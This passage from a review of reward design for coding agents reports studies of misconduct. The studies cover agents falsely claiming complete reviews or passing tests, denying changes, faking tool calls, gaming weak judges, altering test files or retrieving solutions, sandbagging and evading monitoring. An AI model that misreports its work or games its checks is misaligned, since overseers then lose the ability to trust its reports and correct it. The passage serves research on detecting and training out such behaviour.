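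*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) uses tasks on which a program can check what the agent did. The researchers asked agents to review every file in a collection, for example in a security audit of a billing service, and to describe the review's scope. A file counted as missed only if no line unique to it reached the model. Even by this lenient measure, agents missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. Of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed a complete review in 52.8 per cent, did not mention the gap in 27.5 per cent and admitted it in 19.6 per cent. The researchers chose demanding reviews because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates would probably be lower in everyday work.

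Agents sometimes misreport their work even when a user asks directly. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had denied making a change it had made, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

### Judges that accept a confident report

A trainer could add a judge model that reads the agent's work and decides whether it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that such judges are easy to mislead. On tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the judges treated confident closing language as evidence of completion. On AppWorld, where agents operate personal apps and signal completion without a closing message, the judges treated longer and more complex action sequences as evidence of success.

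The best judge on AppWorld scored 0.54 at separating false successes from other cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the sequence of calls to the apps scored 0.95 on new tasks. The log therefore contained enough information to detect most false successes, but the judges used it badly.

Training against a judge like this can teach a model to write whatever the judge scores highly. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the results of tool calls. In training, it learned to add assurances of success to its simulated results, which raised the judge's scores without making the simulation more accurate.

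According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI similarly blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in the study came out after this change. When these models left a review incomplete, they claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap 93.6 per cent of the time. The training may still have had some effect, since there is no version of these models without it for comparison. But admitting failure on impossible tasks evidently didn't carry over to admitting that a review was unfinished when the agent could have completed it.

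### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a reward for honesty that is separate from the reward for the task. After the model answers, it receives a system message instructing it to produce a second output, called a confession. There the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. The score affects only the training of the confession, and nothing the model admits there changes the reward for its answer.

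In attempt C, the agent exported the right data but falsely claimed that all tests had passed. If it admitted in its confession that it had run no tests, it would keep its reward of 1 for the code and also receive the honesty reward. If the trainer instead subtracted 0.5 from the task reward for each admitted fault, the agent would end up with 0.5 if it admitted the false claim and 1 if it successfully denied it.

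OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all responses. Because that figure includes responses in which the model followed its instructions, the share of misbehaviour it didn't confess is higher. If it broke its instructions in half its responses, for example, it failed to confess in 8.8 per cent of those.

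Another experiment tested whether the model would learn to deceive a weak judge in its confessions as well as in its answers. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The judge gave the answers higher scores even as the answers became less accurate. The same judge scored the confessions, but these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

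*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the chances of reward to explain why a model that hacks a task may still admit it. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a coding task properly and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader with a hack. Hacking is then more likely to be rewarded. Denying the hack in the confession might also fool the judge half the time, but admitting it is easy because the model can show exactly what it did. Admitting the hack is more likely to be rewarded than denying it as long as the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time.

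The argument depends on the judge accepting true admissions more often than false denials. To test a claim that the answer met every instruction, the judge may have to check the whole answer, which is as hard as grading the task. If it accepts 95 per cent of false denials and 90 per cent of true admissions, training favours denial. A model might also admit a trivial fault and omit a serious one. The letter was a favourable case because a judge can easily recheck one sentence once the confession identifies it.

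OpenAI says that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were unclear or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is a serious limit for coding agents, because rewarding honesty can make an agent report what it knows but doesn't give it a better test. The agent that trusted its WebAssembly harness, for example, knew of no failure to confess.

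In a follow-up with a newer version of the training, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective, whereas the untrained version more often said it was unsure. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model learns that scoring above 50 per cent will prevent its deployment. The model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. The researchers consider most of these cases borderline, but a developer would most want to know the motive.

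They also tested whether confessions help a monitor detect particular influences on a model's behaviour, such as a hint in the prompt. In many cases, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. Confessions follow a fixed format, so they may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. But the judge doesn't need to know the correct answer in advance, so developers could add confession training to all their ordinary training tasks.

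Because the model writes its answers and confessions with the same weights, training on one could affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main task. Training the reporter therefore can neither harm nor improve the model's performance on that task.

### Comparing the report with the log

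The confession reward does not change how the completion report is rewarded, and the completion report is what users normally read. A more direct approach would score that report by comparing each claim in it with the log of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) lists several tools that link claims to logged evidence, though they are meant for auditing rather than training.

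Yang and colleagues built a detector that could supply such a score. It uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report, compare them with the agent's earlier commands and results, and cite the evidence for each verdict. On 2,356 claims that people had labelled, it found 87 per cent of the unfaithful ones, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60 per cent of them, and 79 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

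They propose scoring the report separately from the task, and warn against rewarding only the absence of false claims. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places but had added it in only six. To report this faithfully, the agent would list the six places and point out that the seventh was missing. An over-cautious agent might withdraw the whole claim. The table compares two illustrative ways to score these reports.

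| Report | −1 for each false claim | (Places reported correctly − places reported wrongly) / 7 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven done | −1 | 0.71 |
| Six done, one not | 0 | 1 |
| No claim about any of them | 0 | 0 |

The first rule gives the agent no reason to prefer the faithful report to silence. The second does, but it still scores the false report well above silence. If one false claim does more harm than six true ones do good, its penalty should be more than 6.

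The detector's mistakes would also shape what the agent learns. In one false alarm, it rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards. Training on such verdicts would encourage needless checks or vaguer reports. An agent could also learn to phrase false claims in ways that the detector misses, so the detector may become less accurate during training. Yang and colleagues have not trained an agent with the detector, and say its effect on honesty and task progress is still untested.

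A reward based on the log needs records that the tools or the training system write and the agent can't edit, because agents can fake tool calls. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, in which at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of such fakes.

### Whether a truthful report improves the work

Rewarding honesty might not improve the code an agent delivers, because an agent can report honestly on bad work. The file reviews give this objection some support. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the most defects.

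| Coverage and report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| At least one line read from every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, complete review claimed | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 76.8% |

Honesty did not cause these misses; admissions were more common in a review of mathematical proofs, where the defects were harder to find. But the figures show that an honest report does not indicate that the work was done well.

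The usual argument for truthful reports is that they let a reviewer find the faults. Agents reported 83.2 per cent of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8 per cent when they had not. A reviewer who can see which files the agent left unread therefore knows where to look first, while a false claim of full coverage gives the reviewer a reason not to look. Admissions also seem reliable. In *AgentSWE*, none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record, and all nine unsupported reports claimed completion.

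False reports also take time to sort out. In the disputes that Yang and colleagues traced, the user sent a median of three further messages, and the agent spent a median of about six minutes on responses and commands. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the result to the wrong repository. It found the mistake only after the user noticed that the original pull request still had conflicts. If the report had named the repository, the user might have spotted the problem at once.

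This reply assumes that somebody reads the report and acts on it. A truthful report will make little difference if the user accepts every change without reading it, and none of these studies measured whether reviewers find more faults when reports are truthful.

Rewarding truth alone also gives an agent no reason to check its work, since "I ran no tests" scores as well as "I ran the tests and they passed" when both are true. A trainer could give 1 for a claim of passing tests that the log confirms, 0.5 for admitting that the agent ran none, and 0 for a false claim that the detector catches. If the detector catches 87 per cent of false claims and the rest get 1, lying scores 0.13 on average, compared with 0.5 for an admission. Lying would score higher only if the agent learned to get more than half its false claims past the detector. The tests would still have to be good, because an agent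 could get the full 1 with a weak test, such as exporting three customers with plain names.

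## Crediting how the work was done in coding

A trainer can use the log of an agent's commands and edits to check the agent's report, or to adjust the reward for how the work was done. Four research groups have tried adjusting the reward, with very different effects on conduct. A monitor that penalises shortcuts changed conduct a great deal. Having the model rank its own attempts raised the pass rate slightly but barely changed conduct. Gated step rewards taught an agent to submit its work, but not to solve more tasks. Weighting the steps within an attempt made a repair agent more accurate and faster, though its developers' results don't cover scope or honest reporting.

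### A monitor for shortcuts

A coding agent can sometimes pass the hidden tests without working out the repair, for example by finding the published fix or altering the files that run the tests. This is reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what its designers wanted to measure.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes first blocking the obvious shortcuts. They removed later changes from each project's history, because these can contain the fix, and switched off network access for tasks that don't need it. They then ran an automated review of the model's attempts to see which shortcuts remained and how often attempts that used them passed. The table shows five of the seven behaviours they counted.

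| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 59.99% |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Altering the files that run the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking up fixes outside the project | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving the solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |

Attempts that retrieved the solution passed about 13 percentage points more often than the rest. If the same gap held among attempts at a single task, pass-or-fail training would reinforce retrieval. But the figures pool many tasks, and retrieval may be more common on some kinds of task than others. Attempts that altered the test files had a low pass rate, but agents may resort to this when they are already stuck, so the low rate doesn't show that it never helps.

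During training, the monitor logs each attempt's commands, network connections, version-control operations, files opened and edited, and final patch. It then compares the log with a list of patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the information that might leak, and the response. When an attempt matches a high-risk pattern, the trainer penalizes individual tokens, which reduces the credit for the shortcut even if the patch passes.

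A fixed list would go out of date as the model learned new shortcuts, so after each stretch of training the team sample recent attempts, favouring those that passed or that triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent inspects the sample, and the team add any recurring shortcuts to the list for the next round.

The next table compares models trained with and without the monitor on three sets of coding tasks. A clean pass is one that doesn't trigger the monitor. The last column is the sum of the other two.

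| Benchmark | Clean passes | Passes that triggered the monitor | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The model trained without the monitor had an overall pass rate almost 8 points higher, but more than a third of all its attempts, passing or failing, triggered the monitor, compared with 1.31 per cent after monitored training. Monitored training raised clean passes by about 20 points and reduced shortcut passes by 28, which suggests that the model could solve many of these tasks without the shortcuts. Without the monitor, clean passes fell sharply late in training, even though many patches still passed the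 tests.

The main weakness is that the model's improvement is measured by the same monitor it was trained against. That monitor counts a pass as clean if it uses a shortcut missing from the list, so some of the model's shortcuts may have changed rather than disappeared. The measure can also undercount clean passes, because it counts a pass as hacked even if the agent would have found the repair anyway. To check for both errors, people could label a sample of passes, or the team could use a second monitor that had no part in the training.

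The listed patterns mostly concern improper access to information and interference with the tests, so attempts A, B and C at the export button would all count as clean. A developer could add a pattern for resetting a file that the user has edited, since that leaves a recognisable command in the log. It would be harder to write a pattern for B's reformatting, because it looks like any other edit.

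### Ranking attempts with the same test result

The monitor can't distinguish between two attempts that both avoid the listed shortcuts. Wu and colleagues' Behavioral Self-Rewarding, described earlier, can do so by having the policy compare attempts with the same outcome. In their main experiments, however, they ranked only the failed attempts.

When every attempt at a task fails, the model learns nothing from the outcome reward, even if one agent found the faulty function and another never opened the right file.

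For each comparison, the policy receives the task, the developer's fix and shortened logs of two attempts, with the agent's private reasoning removed. It doesn't have access to the fix while working on the task. The logs include statistics such as the number of commands the agent ran after its last edit. The policy chooses the attempt that made more useful progress and labels its preference slight, clear or strong.

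A statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns these choices into a score s for each attempt. It assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

and finds the scores that best fit the choices, with more weight on strong preferences. The method then standardises the scores, sets those near the average to zero, and rescales the others to give each attempt a number q between −1 and 1. The final rewards are

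pass: 1 + a₁q

failure: a₀q

The main experiments use a₀ = 0.15 and a₁ = 0, so all passes still earn 1. a₀ and a₁ must always add up to less than 1 so that every pass earns more than every failure.

Suppose four attempts all fail, and their fitted scores are 1.2, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.2. The two middle scores are close enough to the average to be set to zero, and the rewards are 0.15, 0, 0 and −0.15. In the simplest form of GRPO, these rewards are also the advantages, so the model learns a little from a group that would otherwise have provided no training signal.

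Wu and colleagues train with a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With the division, the best and worst failures would get advantages of about +1.41 and −1.41, however small a₀ was. A group in which half the attempts pass would get only +1 and −1, so an opinion about which failures were best and worst would count for more than a real difference in test results.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved without and with the ranking, averaged over three evaluation runs. The second benchmark contains more recent GitHub issues.

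| Model and training length | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench-Live Lite |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 270 steps | 31.0 → 33.2 | 7.1 → 8.7 |
| 14 billion parameters, 400 steps | 32.1 → 34.7 | 6.3 → 8.1 |
| 32 billion parameters, 270 steps | 34.4 → 35.5 | 7.7 → 8.6 |

The gains are all in the same direction, but they are small. The reported margins of error cover repeated evaluations of a trained model, not repeated training runs, whose results could vary more. Random extra rewards of the same size left the smaller model at 30.9 per cent, so the gain seems to depend on the judgements. The comparisons added about 20 per cent to the training time. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, since 270 steps with the ranking gave better results than 400 steps without it.

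Wu and colleagues also tested which attempts were worth ranking, using the 14-billion-parameter model.

| Attempts ranked | Average solved | Solved at least once in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Passes only | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Passes and failures | 33.1% | 44.6% |
| Failures only | 33.2% | 46.6% |

Ranking the passes is the only part of the method that could reward A's care, and it added little to the number of tasks solved. It may still have improved conduct, but this table wouldn't show that because it counts careless and careful passes equally.

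The published statistics on conduct are for the version that ranks failures, which improved the pass rate a little but hardly changed how the agent worked. Across 1,500 attempts, the agent tested its changes after editing in about 31 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for ordinary outcome training, a difference small enough to be chance. It looked at a relevant file before its first edit in 74.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 73.3 per cent. It edited an average of 3.17 files, compared with 3.02, so there is no sign that it kept more closely to the request.

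The quality of the judgements may be one reason. Wu and colleagues compared a sample of them with those of a separate model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement, measured by an F1 score averaged over the two possible verdicts, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7, where guessing would give about 0.5. Agreement also fell somewhat in later training. Another reason may be that the judge is given the correct fix, so it can easily tell which failed attempt came closer to it, but that attempt need not be the more careful one.

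### Step rewards behind a gate

In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave an agent credit for individual steps. The agent earned 0.1 for a correctly formatted action, 0.1 for a tool call that ran without an error, and 0.2 for using the shell, the editor or the submit command. A correctly formatted shell command that ran without an error therefore earned 0.4.

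The final result earned a separate reward: 10 if the patch passed the tests, 0 if it failed them, −1 if the agent submitted without changing anything, and −2 if it never submitted. The gate decides whether the step rewards count. In the main version, they count only if the agent submits a patch that changes the project. (The researchers' formula would also exclude patches that fail the tests, but their description and their comparison of different gates include them.)

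The agent had at most 15 turns. The table shows how some possible attempts would score if every step were valid.

| Attempt | All rewards added together | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for 15 steps and never submits | 4 | −2 |
| Submits an unchanged project after 5 steps | 1 | −1 |
| Submits a failing patch after 5 steps | 2 | 2 |
| Submits a failing patch after 15 steps | 6 | 6 |
| Submits a correct patch after 5 steps | 12 | 12 |

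Without the gate, endless searching earns twice as much as submitting a failing patch after five steps. A correct patch would earn far more, but the 3-billion-parameter model almost never produced one. When Sun and colleagues trained it on the plain sum, the share of attempts in which it submitted a patch fell from 47.6 per cent to 1.4 per cent in 100 training steps. The total reward kept rising while the reward for results fell, because the model had learned to repeat a search command until it ran out of turns.

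The gate prevented the collapse, and the model submitted in 93.8 per cent of attempts after 75 steps. But the gate did not make the model better at repairing code. The model solved 0.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, the same as before, and none of 50 tasks on crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

Most of the rise in submissions on SWE-bench Verified came from empty ones. The share of attempts that submitted an actual change rose only from 19.6 to 22.4 per cent, and about 76 per cent of submissions were empty, compared with 59 per cent before this training. Submitting an untouched project is an easy way to improve the reward, because it loses one point and not submitting loses two. Results were better on the kernel tasks, where the share of attempts with actual changes rose from 12 to 42 per cent.

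Sun and colleagues also tried a gate that opened only when the patch passed. Submissions and changes rose more slowly than with a gate that opened for any submission, probably because the model's patches rarely passed.

These step rewards depend on whether a command works, not whether the task needs it. B's two reformatting edits would earn 0.4 each, and the gate would let them count because B submits a working patch. An agent can still earn more by taking longer, as the two failing patches in the table show.

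### Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

The search loop is an old problem in reinforcement learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards avoid it. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state of the task a potential Φ, usually an estimate of how close that state is to the goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns

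F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards.

If γ = 1 and the potential rises from 0 at the start to 0.3 when the agent finds the faulty file and 0.6 when it reproduces the bug, each advance earns 0.3. An agent that undid an advance and repeated it would lose 0.3 and then regain it, for a net reward of zero.

The potential must also be zero in every final state, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out for tasks of limited length. An agent that finishes from a potential of 0.6 therefore loses 0.6 on its last step. Over the whole attempt, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

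total added reward = Φ(end) − Φ(start) = −Φ(start)

Every attempt at the same task starts in the same state, so the added rewards add up to the same total for every attempt. They therefore can't change which policy is best, even if the potentials are badly wrong. The only benefit of good potentials is that the agent may learn that policy sooner.

This guarantee means that potential-based shaping would have no effect in the simplest form of GRPO, which uses only the total reward of each attempt, because a constant added to every reward cancels. Shaping can help only if the algorithm credits steps separately.

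Ng and colleagues also showed that the condition is necessary. Any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer can assume more about the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives two examples. A bonus at every step can favour longer attempts, as it did for Sun and colleagues, and even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempt scores highest.

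A reward for caution is meant to change the best policy, which would be a fault in a reward added only to help an agent pass the tests. Attempts A, B and C tie under the outcome reward, and a potential-based bonus would add the same amount to all three. To put A ahead, the trainer must use a reward that can change the best policy, which means giving up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

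The trainer then has to decide how much of the pass rate to give up for caution. Suppose a careful way of working passes 80 per cent of the time and a careless one passes 85 per cent. With a bonus of 0.15 for each careful pass, the careful way earns an average reward of 0.80 × 1.15 = 0.92, compared with 0.85 for the careless way. The policy with the highest average reward now passes less often, even though every pass still scores higher than every failure. With a bonus of 0.05, the careful way earns 0.84, less than the careless way.

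### Weighting steps instead of rewarding them

In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) avoid the search loop by keeping step scores out of the reward. A judge model scores every step, but the scores determine only how an attempt's credit is divided among its steps.

Their agent repairs C and C++ programs that fail to compile, and it has no tests to run. A correct repair must compile, but an agent can also make code compile by deleting the line that causes the error or replacing a function with an empty one. When the researchers rewarded compiling alone, the share of attempts that compiled rose early and then fell back, while the share of correct repairs didn't improve.

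They therefore use three levels of reward for the result.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The code does not compile | 0 |
| It compiles, but the repair does not match the meaning of the developer's fix | 0.5 |
| It compiles and the meaning matches | 1 |

The researchers used Kimi K2.5 to judge the meaning. To give it a clean reference, they first cut each developer's fix down to the lines needed to repair the error, then recompiled the project to confirm that those lines were enough. Half of the reduced fixes changed three lines or fewer, in projects with a median of about 308,000 lines of code.

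The same model then gives each step a score s_i from 0 to 1 for moving the repair in the right direction and producing useful information. Looking again at a file the agent has already read scores low. Compiling the code to check a change gets a higher base score, so this design gives some direct credit for checking. If s̄ is the average score over the attempt, weighted by the length of each step, the weight of step i is

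s_i / s̄ when the attempt's advantage is positive

c × max(2 − s_i / s̄, 0.1) when it is negative

The constant c keeps the average weight at 1. The trainer multiplies the attempt's advantage by the weight of each step. For an attempt with three equally long steps, the results would be:

| Step score | Credit if the attempt's advantage is +0.5 | Credit if it is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
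| 0.6 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

A good step gains more from a successful attempt and loses less from an unsuccessful one. Because the average weight is always 1, the agent can't raise an attempt's reward by adding high-scoring steps. The weights are never negative, so a bad step in a successful attempt can lose its credit but can't be penalized. If the judge gave B's reformatting a low score, training would still reinforce it slightly. The weights apply only to attempts that compile, because the researchers did not want to assign credit within code that doesn't build.

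Li, Su and colleagues tested the step scores by continuing to train a 30-billion-parameter model from one saved copy, with and without the scores. On 400 separate tasks, the model trained with the scores repaired 53 per cent correctly and averaged 17.0 steps per attempt, compared with 48 per cent and 23.5 steps for the model trained without them. It solved 36 tasks that the other missed, and missed 16 that the other solved, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.006). The significance test accounts for variation between tasks, but not between training runs.

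The evidence for the three-level reward is weaker. A model trained from the same checkpoint without the middle level solved 47.5 per cent of tasks, only two fewer tasks than the model trained with it. But the model without the middle level produced code that compiled less often, and it reached the step limit more often, so the middle level may have helped the other model finish its work.

A judge model decides which repairs are correct, so its errors affect the accuracy figures. The researchers had people label 400 patches without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the verdicts matched their labels for 90 per cent of the patches. The judge wrongly accepted 24 patches, 11 of which only suppressed the error message, and wrongly rejected 16. Correcting for these errors gives estimated success rates of 51.7 and 45.5 per cent, so the gain remains.

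The agent also became more efficient, making fewer failed edits and finishing before the step limit more often. This is better conduct, but it isn't clear evidence of better checking, because the environment already requires the agent to compile successfully before it can finish, regardless of the step scores. The judge also focuses on changes related to the original error, so the scores are a poor guide to whether the agent left the rest of the project alone.

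Li, Su and colleagues also limit which failures the agent learns from. If a container fails to start or the compiler runs out of memory, they exclude the agent's actions from the update. An ordinary outcome reward would give that attempt zero and make all its steps less likely, even though those steps didn't cause the fault. They still count the zero in the group average, which slightly raises the advantages of the other attempts. The researchers report that early runs often collapsed or became unstable when they removed any one of these safeguards.

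### The case against step rewards

Scoring each step had a poor reputation by early 2025. In its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek listed process reward models, which are trained to score steps, among its unsuccessful attempts. It gave three reasons: general reasoning has no obvious unit for a step, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and a policy trained against a learned judge will exploit the judge's mistakes. DeepSeek concluded that the benefits were too small to justify the extra computation.

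The first reason matters less for a coding agent, because each tool call is a natural step. The other two still apply. *TRIAGE* showed on household tasks that the same judge model can raise or lower the success rate, depending on whether it reasons before it labels a step. The human check by Li, Su and colleagues covered whole patches, so it does not directly measure how accurate their step scores are.

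The search loop that Sun and colleagues describe goes beyond DeepSeek's third reason because it didn't depend on a judge making a mistake. Simple rules assigned the step rewards, and every command that earned them was valid, but the total reward was still a poor measure of progress. Li, Su and colleagues cite similar failures elsewhere, in which models pursued high-scoring steps and sometimes collapsed early in training when the trainer summed the scores.

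They also note that if rewards are combined before GRPO compares the attempts, the reward that varies most can dominate the result. If the test reward ranges from 0 to 1 while the step rewards add up to anything from 0 to 6, the number of steps will usually decide which attempts training reinforces. Giving the step rewards a low weight helps, except in groups where every attempt fails, because GRPO's division then cancels the weight.

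Finer credit isn't always better. Li, Su and colleagues gave the model a signal for every token by training it to match a copy of itself that could see hints about the repair. The two versions they tried solved about 36 and 35 per cent of tasks, compared with about 48 per cent for the model without this training. The second version tended to finish too soon, after about 12 steps instead of 21. The researchers attribute both failures to the many tokens, such as file paths and formatting, that have little to do with whether a repair succeeds.

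The best evidence for step scores in coding is therefore the 5-point gain that Li, Su and colleagues got from using them as weights. That gain comes from one model and one kind of repair, whereas step supervision in mathematics has a longer record. Their result shows that step scores can help a coding agent, but not that weighting works better than adding, because they did not train a version that added the same scores to the reward.

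## Judges, rubrics and users as sources of reward

A compiler accepts a repair that merely hides the error, so Li, Su and colleagues needed a judge model to determine whether their agent had fixed the error. Much of the other behaviour that tests miss is also hard to check automatically. No simple program can determine whether a question was worth asking or whether the user would have welcomed an extra edit, so a trainer who wants to reward such behaviour has to rely on the judgement of a model or the user.

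### Three demands on a verifier

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team set three requirements for a verifier, meaning anything that produces a reward. It should be scalable, so that it is practical to run on every attempt in a training run. It should be faithful, so that its score reflects what the user wanted rather than a narrower proxy. It should be robust, so that the score stays accurate on unusual work and while a model trains to raise it. The team say that most verifiers meet only two of these requirements.

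| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | No, they cover little of the intent | Fairly |
| Judge model | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model learns to exploit it |
| Expert review | No | Yes | Yes |

These ratings are rough. The team's own behaviour monitor detected models passing tests by improper means, and on AppWorld the best judge model was barely better than chance at identifying false successes.

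*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple account of how a judge model goes wrong:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in a judge's scores averages out over many attempts, but bias doesn't. A judge may favour long answers, flattery, or assurances that the work is correct. Suppose four attempts are equally good, and the judge gives three of them 0.60. The fourth gets 0.64 because it includes a paragraph saying that its work is correct. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the fourth attempt is reinforced as strongly as if it alone had passed its tests.

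### Checklists for web pages

A web page can run without errors and still look broken or fail to respond to a click. For web page tasks, the Qwen Team built a judge that uses the code and screenshots to score each page against a checklist. The checklists average 25.9 items. About 38 per cent of the items concern whether the page works and 19 per cent concern its content. The rest cover appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

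The team used this judge to rank eight models on 671 tasks and compared the result with human ratings. Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation, was 0.81 with one judge model and 0.905 with another. A second measure, Kendall's, implies that the judges ordered 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models as people did.

Agreement was much lower on individual pages. When people had compared two pages made for the same task, the judges reached the same verdict only 34 to 41 per cent of the time. Guessing would match people's verdicts half the time if every comparison had a winner, and about a third of the time if ties were as likely as a win for either page. This matters for reinforcement learning, which compares attempts at one task, whereas the ranking of models averages over hundreds. Random errors would average out over a long training run, but a bias shared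 by the judges would not. The near-perfect agreement between the two judge models doesn't rule out such a bias, since both come from the Qwen family.

Training exposed a bias towards longer code in judges that looked only at code and screenshots. Policies trained against these judges raised their scores by writing more and more CSS and JavaScript, which control a page's appearance and behaviour.

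The team's alternative, the interactive judge, operates the page. A planner model reads the task and a description of the page, then writes a full list of clicks, scrolls and form entries. A program carries these out in a real browser and records what happens. A judge model then scores frames from the recording against the checklist. This judge could click the export button and see whether a file arrived, which no screenshot would show. Whether it noticed the missing archived customers would depend on the checklist.

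Policies trained with the interactive judge scored higher on test tasks, and their code did not keep growing. The team attribute this to the judge's reliance on how the page behaves when it runs. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge also reads the source code, so a policy might still raise its score through the code. The planner also fixes every action in advance to save computation and avoid compounding mistakes, so it can't follow up on unexpected results.

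The team also used the interactive judge to choose the best of four pages for each task, then fine-tuned a model on the chosen pages. The model's score on a human-rated benchmark rose from 78 to 84. Its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1,509 to 1,545, but that benchmark uses the same interactive judge. Both gains are relative to the model before fine-tuning, so they include any benefit that training on unselected pages would have brought.

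### Judges that skip the checking

Whole software projects are too varied to check with a fixed list of clicks, so the Qwen Team used an agent as the judge. The agent turns the specification into a checklist, inspects the project and gives it a score. The team tested this judge on projects that had hidden test suites, with up to four versions of each project.

The judge had many of the faults that trainers want to remove from coding agents. It often read the code without running anything, or wrote tests too simple to expose a bug. Sometimes it fixed a project's bugs before scoring it, or argued that a failing behaviour was acceptable.

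The judge picked the version with the best hidden-test score more often as successive instructions told it to test the whole program, leave the code alone and read less of it. Its success rate rose from 57.9 per cent under an early set of instructions to 67.4 per cent under a later one. A further set, with long lists of forbidden commands, lowered the rate to 59.6 per cent. The choice of model also mattered. With the better instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 70.4 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5 per cent.

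An imperfect judge can still be useful for filtering training data. A model fine-tuned on 9,139 attempts that the judge had approved scored 23.5 on a benchmark of whole projects, compared with 21.6 for one fine-tuned on the same number of randomly chosen attempts. A model fine-tuned on all 19,050 attempts scored 24.8, but training it took more computation.

### What users complain about

The Qwen Team call users the most faithful verifiers because the intent is their own. Users seldom give scores, so the team had a model infer their opinions from their next messages. The data came from 125,528 conversations between senior engineers at the company and a coding assistant. Writing "No, revert it" or rephrasing the same request counts as a rejection. Accepting the result and adding a new requirement can count as approval.

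This produced labels for 535,737 rounds, each made up of one user message and the assistant's full response. Excluding the opening rounds, which only set the task, 20.0 per cent of the labels were negative, 3.5 per cent positive and the rest neutral. The model also assigned a reason to each complaint.

| Reason | Share of complaints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty execution | 56.6% | The delete button does not appear on the page |
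| Misunderstanding | 21.1% | The assistant changed the wrong button |
| Omission | 8.9% | A report ignores the required time window |
| Overreach | 6.3% | The assistant changed colours without permission |
| Inefficiency | 4.9% | The assistant keeps stopping to wait for the user |
| Poor communication | 2.1% | The analysis is too unclear to follow |

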